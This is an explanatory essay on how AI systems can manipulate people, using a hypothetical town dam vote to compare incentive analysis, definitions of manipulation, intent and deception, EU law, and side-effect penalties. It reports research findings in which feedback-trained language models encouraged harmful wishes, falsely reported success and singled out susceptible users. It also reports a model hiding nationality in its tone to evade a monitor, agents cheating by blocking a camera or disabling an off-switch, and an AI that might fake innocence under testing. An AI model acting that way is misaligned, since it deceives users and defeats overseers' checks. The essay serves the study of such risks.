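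Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it acceptable for a platform to try to win loyalty through good service. They changed the score that decides which systems get copied, calculating it as if tastes had developed without the system's influence. Across 100 runs with different random starts, all three methods slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. The policy baseline, which used hypothetical random recommendations, did slightly better than the other two. The change increased training time by less than 15%.

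Tastes still drifted. Even a system that recommended articles at random caused some drift, because users grew fonder of anything they saw. An accurate system causes more drift, since it keeps showing people what they already like. In the paper's terms, this environment was not stable.

### What remains after the repair

Removing an incentive makes an AI indifferent to people's opinions, and an indifferent AI can do a lot of damage. Suppose sending any message lowers the AI's score by 0.01 points. With alarm held at 20%, a forecast would earn 0.39 and silence 0.40, so the AI stays silent and the dam wins with 55%. If the agreement then requires a forecast, and the alarming wording loses fewer points because it is shorter, the AI sends that wording and the dam gets 60%. The AI has no incentive to frighten anybody in either case, but the results are the same as if its goal were for the dam to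 win.

How serious this is depends on whether the town's opinions are stable. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single example can prove instability, but stability seems hard to prove and is a matter of degree. In their example of instability, the posts that a user finds most interesting may also be the ones that radicalise the user. Their argument that political beliefs already withstand competing pressures is reasonable for ordinary campaigns, but weaker for an AI that talks to every resident each day, because the competing pressures may be too small to balance the AI's influence.

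The modified score is also difficult to calculate for anything that takes more than one step. Suppose the AI's forecast leads the council to close a bridge, and the score counts both votes for the dam and road accidents. The closure prevents accidents, which should count, and alarms residents, which should not. To calculate the score, we would need a town where the bridge is closed to drivers but residents feel as they would if it were open, and no experiment can produce one. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl which implies that most multi-step effects of this kind can't be identified from experiments. A simulation can calculate them because it can run the same case twice with the same chance events and combine the results. In a real town, the answer depends on further assumptions that the AI and the town might well dispute.

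The paper lists other practical obstacles. Somebody has to decide which variables the diagram contains, and it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables. Opinions have to be at least partly observable. Deciding what to call delicate is also a moral decision. If the drafters protect residents' alarm but forget their trust in the town's engineers, an AI whose goal is to win votes for the dam can influence that trust instead.

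### Language models trained on users' reactions

These analyses predict what an optimal agent would do. Real training might never produce the manipulative strategy, or might produce behavior the diagram doesn't show. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on language models. They mostly used Llama 3 8B, a small chat model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users.

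| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying a cigarette | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
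| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The advice setting matches the theory well because the model's answer affects what the user decides, the decision affects how the user feels afterwards, and that feeling affects the rating. The user's decision therefore lies on a path to the score. Agreeing with extreme views is different because the user already holds them, and the model can earn its thumbs-up without changing them. This flattery may still harm a town's politics, but we can explain it without an incentive to change people's opinions.

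In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested a population in which only some users rewarded harmful answers. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else proper advice. An inspector who interviewed 30 users at random would have about a 55% chance of meeting none of the 2%. A group of that size can decide a close vote, since moving 2% of the residents from "no" to "yes" raises support from 49% to 51%.

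Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage the booking with remarks about the weather at the destination, which the judge was less likely to catch. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on common tests for flattery and toxic language.

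These experiments used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of users who gave such feedback would be enough. Training on simulated users may become common anyway, as *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a growing body of work whose authors see substantial promise in it.

Some evidence also comes from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how Meta trained versions of its chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart symbol that users can attach to an answer. Two of these versions were compared with the ordinary chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each of the three. The version that gave hearts a small weight in training received 9.7% more of them than the ordinary chatbot, and the version with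 three times that weight received 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight rose, and both versions scored lower on safety. The most visible change was a more bubbly tone, and with too much weight on hearts, the model began to end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

This experiment shows that a company can make real users react differently to a chatbot by training it on their reactions. It doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated anyone, because it counted hearts, not changes in what people believed. Users may have given more hearts simply because they liked a friendlier tone. The reward for hearts also tended to penalise justified refusals, which users rarely give hearts, so the designers had to counteract it with other rewards.

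### Rewards that ignore later consequences

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of path-specific objectives to training language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, trains each action on all the rewards that follow it, so the system may learn to use one step to set up a reward several steps later. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step, plus the approval of an overseer who judges how useful the action will be in future. The overseer must make this judgment without waiting to see the action's results.

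In one experiment, a model reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The first model had an incentive to use nationality because it predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

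With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its text. In a published example, a Welsh teacher has an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the rewritten text presents these figures as a strength. For an otherwise identical English teacher, the text presents the same figures as a concern because they leave very little disposable income. The monitoring model did not detect this. To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, and the model's performance fell sharply. The same change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which did not use nationality.

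In this small example, an AI influences a later decision through tone, despite a monitor meant to prevent it. However, the later decision was the model's own, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is old by 2026 standards. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program before writing the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA training, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones.

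The researchers then made approval depend on results. A frozen copy of the model finished each task, and its success determined the approval for the earlier step. The smuggling came back, because a tone that misled the frozen copy now earned approval. Approval therefore has to depend on whether the plan looks good to the overseer, which limits the system to plans the overseer can understand. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the system will miss some excellent plans as a result, and they did not recommend the method for the systems available in early 2025.

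*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with an overseer that is a trained program. In the test, a small grid game, the agent should push one box into a hole, but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA with perfect approval. With the best of Heath's trained overseers, the agent also did not cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

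MONA does not remove the incentive to influence people when the AI can gain reward by doing so in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example, and most of what the therapy-style chatbot learned is of this type. A single alarming broadcast before the dam vote is another example if the AI gets its reward as soon as the votes are in.

The town could try to avoid this by rewarding the AI only for the approval of its own officers, who would judge each message before anyone votes. The AI would then gain nothing from the result of the vote. But the path theorem, which Farquhar and colleagues apply to their own method, shows that the AI would still have an incentive to influence the approval itself. It could gain by convincing an officer that a message will do good, whether or not it will. This would shift some of the risk from the voters to the officers, which may still be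 worthwhile, since a few trained people are easier to protect than a whole town.

All these methods change what training rewards, but a trained system may pursue something else. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA removes the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, but a model may still act on a character it acquired by other means. An AI that had learned from its other training to favour large dams could send the alarming wording even if it earned no reward for doing so. The town would still build the dam, even though the diagram of the AI's training would contain no path through the residents' alarm.

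## Definitions of manipulation

The town would want to forbid an AI from frightening voters, whatever its training rewards, and such behavior is usually called manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reviewed definitions of manipulation and found four recurring components: the manipulator has an incentive to influence someone, intends to do so, acts covertly and causes harm. Most of the definitions they discuss use only some of the four, and there are reasonable arguments against requiring any one of them.

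### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Engineers can look for an *incentive* by tracing paths through a causal influence diagram. An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may have too little data or ability to act on it. It isn't necessary either. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme example of an untrained system that acts at random and manipulates somebody perfectly by chance. A more realistic example is a language model that imitates manipulative characters from novels in its training data. It was trained to predict text, not to affect readers, so examining only its objective would not reveal the problem.

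*Intent* is supposed to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from systems that do so by accident. Many systems try random actions while learning to see what earns reward. One such action might earn reward by influencing a person covertly and harmfully, but it seems odd to call a single accident manipulation. Carroll and colleagues, however, cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Financial law also varies, since market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

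Hal Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, borrows from criminal law to measure intent. In his basic definition, an AI system intended a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. An outsider can often check the first two conditions, but checking the others requires some knowledge of the system's predictions and goals.

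*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI is trying to change them. Because people's own reports are unreliable, researchers might instead measure how well people understand the system, for example by asking them to predict what it will do. Covertness is not sufficient for manipulation, since hardly any pupil understands how a maths program picks the next exercise, yet the program is not manipulating them. Whether covertness is necessary is more disputed. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) mentions guilt trips, which can work even on someone who sees exactly what is going on.

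The philosopher Michael Klenk describes manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless", meaning that manipulators don't care whether their influence shows people good reasons for what they do. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence are either persuaded, if they accept it, or coerced, if they don't. But a guilt trip leaves its victim with more than one acceptable option, so it isn't coercion in their sense. Klenk seems right that manipulation isn't always hidden, which means that an AI couldn't excuse an alarming forecast by explaining how its wording works.

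Some apparent cases of manipulation don't involve *harm*. If organ-donor forms register everyone who doesn't opt out, registrations rise greatly, because many people leave a form as it is. The form doesn't give anybody a reason to donate, but it may well save lives. Harm isn't sufficient for manipulation either, since honest arguments can persuade a town to build a dam that later fails. Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* separates *process harm*, the damage done by subverting someone's reasoning even if the attempt fails, from *outcome harm*, a change in beliefs or behaviour that goes against the person's interests.

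### Bypassed deliberation

In a 2021 paper on language agents, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a definition that leaves out intent. As Carroll and colleagues report, it requires that the person's response benefits the AI. The response must also come about in at least one of three ways:

- the AI bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person acquired a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an inappropriate emotion;
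- the person faced a penalty from the AI for responding differently.

The last of these includes threats, which Carroll and colleagues would class as coercion. An AI that profits from the dam benefits from the alarming forecast but threatens nobody, so whether it manipulates voters depends on the other two. Both wordings state the same facts, but one produces 20 percentage points more support, so something other than the facts has influenced the vote. This looks like bypassed deliberation.

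The comparison doesn't show which wording bypassed people's reasoning, though. If the storm is dangerous, 60% alarm may be reasonable, and the plain wording may have made people feel too safe. To call an emotion faulty, the town needs a view of how worried a reasonable person would be, and the AI can dispute that view. Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition also covers a harmless story that plays on its readers' emotions.

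### What an AI intends

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a more exact definition of intent. It starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. It assumes that the agent acts on its own beliefs to maximise expected *utility*, a number for how much it values each result.

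Under the first definition, an action is intended if the agent performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to do better. The AI's alarming broadcast meets this definition, but so does any other deliberate act.

Intended effects need a second definition. Take an action a, a set of variables O, and a list of alternative actions. The agent *intends to affect* O by doing a if some set O′, which contains O and may be larger, meets two conditions. One is that some alternative a′ would be at least as good as a if O′ took the values that a gives it:

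$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(a)\big] \;\le\; \max_{a'}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(a',\; O' \leftarrow O'_a)\big]$$

The other is that no smaller set contained in O′ has this property.

In the dam vote, the AI's utility is the share of votes for the dam, which is 0.60 with the alarming wording and 0.40 with the plain wording. If 60% of residents became alarmed even with the plain wording, the AI's utility would also be 0.60, so it would have no reason to prefer the alarming wording. The AI therefore intends to affect residents' alarm. This test for intent changes the message but keeps the effect on alarm, whereas the test for an instrumental control incentive keeps the message but removes its effect on alarm.

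The condition about smaller sets excludes side effects. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, so Rufus's death alone explains his action, and he doesn't intend Sibella's death. If Louis wanted both of them dead, he would still plant the bomb if only one of them were going to die anyway. Only the two deaths together would explain his action, so he would intend each death.

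The choice of alternatives can change which effects the AI is found to intend. Suppose the AI earns an extra 0.10 for sending any forecast, so the alarming wording earns 0.70. Compared with the plain wording, the AI intends only to alarm people, because the plain wording would earn the same 0.70 with alarm at 60%. Compared with silence, it intends both to inform and to alarm, because silence with alarm at 60% would earn only 0.60.

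Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define which outcome an agent intends. If an agent intends to affect a variable, it intends whichever of the variable's possible outcomes is best for the agent. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation therefore intended to affect the patient's survival but did not intend the death.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to this rule with the example of a recommender whose goal is to keep users watching. Its best possible outcome is a user who falls asleep with the app running, but it can't bring this about. Under the older rule, the recommender intends only that outcome, not the viewing it actually causes.

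Their own definition refers to *settings*, where a setting fixes the value of every chance input. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a particular setting if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes the outcome's variable, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings. The set for the outcome's variable includes the setting in question.
2. Some alternative policy would do at least as well as π if, in those settings, the variables in Y took the values that π gives them.
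3. No smaller set of variables or settings meets the second condition.

An agent can't intentionally cause something it believes would happen whatever it did. In the dam vote, the AI therefore doesn't intentionally alarm residents whom the plain wording would have alarmed anyway. That leaves two thirds or four fifths of the alarmed residents as people it could have alarmed intentionally, depending on which model of residents' nerve is correct. The town may be unable to find out which model is correct, so it might be able to prove that the AI meant to alarm people, but not which people.

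The definition also excludes side effects that the agent foresees. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. Likewise, an AI that picks the alarming wording because it is shorter doesn't intend to frighten anyone, even if it predicts the effect perfectly. Lawyers have a broader concept, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. The town would probably want the broader concept in an agreement.

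Ward and colleagues also provide a test for outsiders who don't know the agent's goals. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. The town could tell the AI that 60% of residents were already alarmed and would remain alarmed, then see whether it still chose the alarming wording. In one trial, they instructed GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

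Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it more cautious. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their main definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and alters its policy only for a strictly better result. A very capable AI might come closer to meeting these conditions than GPT-4 did, but it might also recognise the test and keep the alarming wording to look innocent.

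### Deception by true statements

Deception combines intent with false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition that Ward, Toni and colleagues developed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition and it is false;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

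The definition relies on beliefs inferred from behaviour, so it can apply to machines without any claim about their inner life. The paper illustrates it with a war game in which T attacks only if S retreats. If S is weak but holds its ground, T acts as though S were strong. T has a false belief, S doesn't share it, and S intended to prevent the attack, so S has deceived T without making any statement.

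In the dam vote, the obvious proposition to test is "a storm is coming". Residents believe it after the alarming forecast, but it is true, so the second condition fails and the AI hasn't deceived anyone about the storm. True statements can still deceive, however. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a friend tells a traveller about real plane crashes, and the traveller may come to believe that the flight is unusually dangerous. If the friend doesn't believe this and mentions the crashes to keep the traveller at home, all three conditions hold.

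The town could therefore look for a false proposition that the alarming forecast led residents to believe, such as "our houses will certainly flood", but it may not find one. Residents who know that the chance of a flood is 40% can be calm or terrified without being mistaken. The definition does not cover alarming wording that raises fear but leaves beliefs accurate. It also does not cover an AI that spreads a false belief it holds itself.

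Silence is deceptive only if people draw a conclusion from it. If residents just guess whether a storm is coming, the AI hasn't given them a false belief. If an agreement required the AI to report every storm, residents would reasonably take silence to mean that none was coming. An AI that then stayed silent about a storm to win their votes would deceive them.

### The prosecutor and the judge

People can also be influenced without false beliefs or faulty reasoning. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge initially believes a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and convicts if the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order, but must tell the judge the method and report the result honestly.

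Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. An investigation that always finds the truth leads to 30% convictions. The prosecutor can do better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three sevenths of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Result is "guilty" | Result is "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

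Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that half of those convicted are innocent.

No investigation can lead the judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. A judge who reasons correctly may raise or lower the estimated chance of guilt in each case, but these estimates must average 30%, the initial chance. If the judge convicts a share c of defendants, and the estimate in each of these cases is at least 50%, the average across all cases is at least 0.5c. So c can't exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%.

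The prosecutor has an incentive and acts intentionally, but does nothing covert and does not bypass the judge's reasoning. Whether the judge is harmed depends on the baseline. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as with no investigation, but would have reached it in all 100 with a truthful investigation.

The residents in the dam vote are less rational than this judge, because rewording that adds no facts changes their votes. But an AI could also change the votes of perfectly rational residents. Suppose they approve the dam if the chance of a severe storm is at least 50%, and the chance is initially 30%. The AI publishes a rule that it will send an alert before every severe storm and in three sevenths of other cases. Even though residents understand the rule, the dam has a 60% chance of approval.

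This weakens the protection that a message office provides by accepting only "low", "moderate" or "severe". An AI that decides where "severe" begins can set the threshold so that the label also covers many harmless storms. The town should therefore define the categories itself, or require the AI to report the probability of a severe storm.

*Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) applies the same constraint on average beliefs to a persuader who changes what people remember. In its simplest model, a person has one memory that bears on a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose, for example, that the memory points to the right answer 80% of the time and the person recalls it half the time. A persuader then raises the chance of recall to 90% for memories that favour one answer and lowers it to 10% for memories that favour the other. The person knows this and corrects for it.

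The share of people who are 80% confident in the favoured answer rises from 25% to 45%. Confidence falls from 50% to 26% among people who recall nothing, because a favourable memory would probably have come to mind. Average confidence stays at 50%, but an election result could still change because it depends on how many people pass a confidence threshold. In Leung's general model, people with many memories can become almost certain of the wrong answer.

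### Manipulative style and changed minds

A rule against manipulation could forbid certain methods or certain results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, for at least five exchanges.

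In half of these conversations, the model was also instructed to use manipulative techniques. In the other half, the instructions didn't mention such techniques, and the model was instructed not to invent information or deceive. Participants then rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

The study reports *odds ratios*. In the public-policy experiments, 232 of 508 people switched sides after talking to the model without manipulative instructions, so the odds of switching were 232 to 276, or 0.84. With flip cards, 174 of 553 switched, so the odds were 0.46. The odds ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.46 = 1.83, and a ratio above 1 means people switched more often with the model than with the cards. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model with manipulative instructions and the second for the model without them.

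| What participants did | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Held their original view much more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or risked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Several of the smaller ratios are compatible with no effect. The health results may be low partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country may not reliably predict results in another.

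Manipulative style did not reliably predict changed minds. In the public-policy conversations, another language model searched each reply for eight techniques, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% without them, but the number of people influenced did not differ significantly. With the instructions, more people became firmer in their views in the finance conversations, and more switched sides in the health conversations.

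Results varied by technique. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were *less* likely to end with a changed mind, while those in which it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to fear more often with people who were already resisting persuasion.

It is also difficult to count manipulation techniques reliably. The language model that did the counting was 95% accurate on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. Its agreement with experts on a small sample was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The town and the AI could therefore use the same list of forbidden techniques and still classify many messages differently.

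An inspector can apply a definition by method to a single message without knowing how anyone voted. But the study defines an appeal to fear as exaggerating a real danger or inventing one, so a true forecast in alarming words might not count as manipulation. A definition by outcome would include that forecast, but it would also include the plain forecast, which lowers support for the dam from 55% to 40%. The study's own measure of outcomes includes people persuaded by good arguments. Neither kind of definition singles out the alarming forecast, which may be why lawmakers have combined the two.

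### A definition in European law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems. A system falls under the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- it uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
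- it thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- that decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The article therefore requires a method, an effect on reasoning, a changed decision and harm. The word "purposefully" suggests intent, but "objective or effect" means that a system can break the rule without aiming to distort behaviour. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 likewise cover systems that learn manipulation from their training data or from human feedback, even if no person intended it. They exclude lawful persuasion from the ban if it is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

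Franklin and colleagues criticised the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which already had most of this wording, for leaving key terms undefined. "Subliminal", for instance, might cover only stimuli that people don't notice, such as an image that flashes by too quickly. They prefer a broader meaning that also includes cases where people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions and values. Many ordinary recommender systems would fit that meaning, so the other conditions would have to separate out the harmful ones.

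The alarming forecast would probably escape the ban. It contains no hidden stimulus and no falsehood, so the town would have to argue that the wording was purposefully manipulative, and show that it impaired residents' judgment and changed their decisions. A randomised comparison could show that wording changes votes, but not whether fear made residents' judgment of the storm worse or better. The town would also have to show that the dam was a significant harm, but that was the question residents were voting on.

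The ban would be even harder to apply to silence, because an AI that says nothing doesn't obviously use a technique. The definition of deception that Franklin and colleagues propose would help in one case, because it includes a system that falsely represents what it knows. Their example is an AI that has information but doesn't disclose it when asked. The town could therefore object if it had asked for a forecast and the AI pretended not to have one. But the definition also requires likely significant harm, which raises the argument about the dam again.

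The harm condition also makes testing difficult. The DeepMind team could not ethically cause participants significant harm, so it used small stakes, such as a bonus of a few dollars. Such experiments can show that a system can change decisions, but someone still has to judge whether the same ability would cause serious harm in a real election.

Franklin and colleagues also object that the ban covers behaviour but not preferences. An AI could change what people want without immediately affecting what they do, and the harmful decision might come much later. The AI could spend ten years making residents fond of large construction projects, then send them a plain forecast before the vote. The residents would approve the dam because they wanted it.

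## Compared with what? Baselines and changing preferences

Most of these definitions compare what an AI did with what might have happened otherwise, and the choice of that baseline can determine the verdict. In the dam vote, the plain forecast looks like the bigger intrusion if we compare both wordings with silence, because only the plain one reverses the result. But the alarming forecast reverses the result if we compare it with the plain one. The table shows each action's effect on the vote for the dam, in percentage points. In the last row, the AI tosses a coin for each resident to choose the wording, which alarms 40% of residents and splits the vote evenly.

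| Baseline | Plain wording | Alarming wording | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (55% for the dam) | −15 | +5 | 0 |
| Plain wording (40%) | 0 | +20 | +15 |
| Alarming wording (60%) | −20 | 0 | −5 |
| Coin toss (50%) | −10 | +10 | +5 |

An AI with the goal of getting the dam built would propose silence as the baseline, because its best message would then count as a 5-point nudge. Opponents of the dam would propose the plain wording. The numbers don't show which baseline is better.

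### Penalties for side effects

AI safety researchers ran into this problem when they tried to stop AI agents from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly and would break a vase on the shortest route. Designers can't list every such object, so they subtract a general penalty for changing the world. At each step, the agent receives

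$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the detour costs little. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn that reward any other way.

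The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid game where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. But once the customer eats the sushi, the change is irreversible, so agents with this baseline often took the dish off the belt. If an agreement used this baseline, the AI would have a reason to keep the town as it was on the day of signing. If residents began to change their minds about the dam on their own, the AI would lose points unless it stopped them.

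The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It solves the sushi problem, because the customer eats in both worlds. But in another game, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent keeps losing points while the vase is whole. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. Similarly, if the town in the dam vote rewards an AI for a plain forecast, the AI could send one, collect the reward, and then spread a vague rumour that returns alarm to the 50% that silence would have produced. The town would then vote as if it had never received the forecast.

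The *stepwise inaction baseline* takes everything the agent has done so far as given and compares its next action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing a change later. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt breaks nothing at that moment, and by the time the vase falls, doing nothing would no longer save it. The designers therefore have to predict how the world would develop after the action and after inaction, and compare the two predictions.

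### Measuring the distance

The penalty also depends on how we measure distance from the baseline. One measure asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so breaking a hundred costs no more. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead:

$$d(s_t;\,s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

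Here S is the set of all possible states, and R(x; s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from x to s. For example, a world of three vases, each whole or broken, has eight states. Breaking one vase makes four of them unreachable, for a penalty of 4/8, and breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a penalty of 7/8.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

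$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

Q_i(s, a) is the best score the agent could expect on goal i after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The extra goals can be random. In the grid games, five random goals were enough to prevent most side effects, because actions that spoil one goal tend to spoil many.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off. If it disables the switch, it can pursue every goal better than it could when switched off, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues compared versions of their method that differed in one feature each:

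| Version | Leaves its off-switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't interfere with other processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes |
| Starting-state baseline | no | yes | no |
| Inaction baseline | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | no | yes | yes |

The stepwise baseline is clearly the best of these for a small game, but it would protect a town badly. Whatever the AI has already done becomes part of the baseline. If an agreement limited each message to a one-point effect on the vote, the AI could send 20 messages and move the vote by 20 points without breaking the limit. Doing nothing also never incurs a penalty, so the AI may withhold the forecast. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, an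 AI that ran the town's power station could compare anything it did with a blackout.

Both distance measures also depend on what the *agent* can do, so the penalty for manipulating people shrinks as manipulation gets easier for the AI. This problem is more serious with a superintelligence. If the AI can swing the town's opinion in either direction at any time, every opinion remains within its reach, and a version of relative reachability that counts only irreversible changes would not penalize it for moving the vote.

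Researchers are still developing these penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the penalty's strength while the system runs, which gives statistical guarantees about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Designers still have to choose the baseline action.

### How people would have changed anyway

People's opinions change even without AI, so a fairer baseline might be how those opinions would have changed on their own. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate this for users of a recommender. Ideally, they wanted to know how tastes develop in people who can see all the available content and have time to take it in. No such people exist, so they used a recommender that shows random items and called the resulting changes *natural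 preference shifts*.

They tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. Users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their tastes there. A recommender trained for long-run engagement did so, gathering most users' tastes in one place. The team then trained another recommender with a penalty, scoring it on the sum of three figures: engagement judged by users' tastes at the time, by their tastes at the start, and by the tastes they would have developed if shown random items.

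| Whose tastes judge the items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users as they were at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users as they were at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users as they would have been with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

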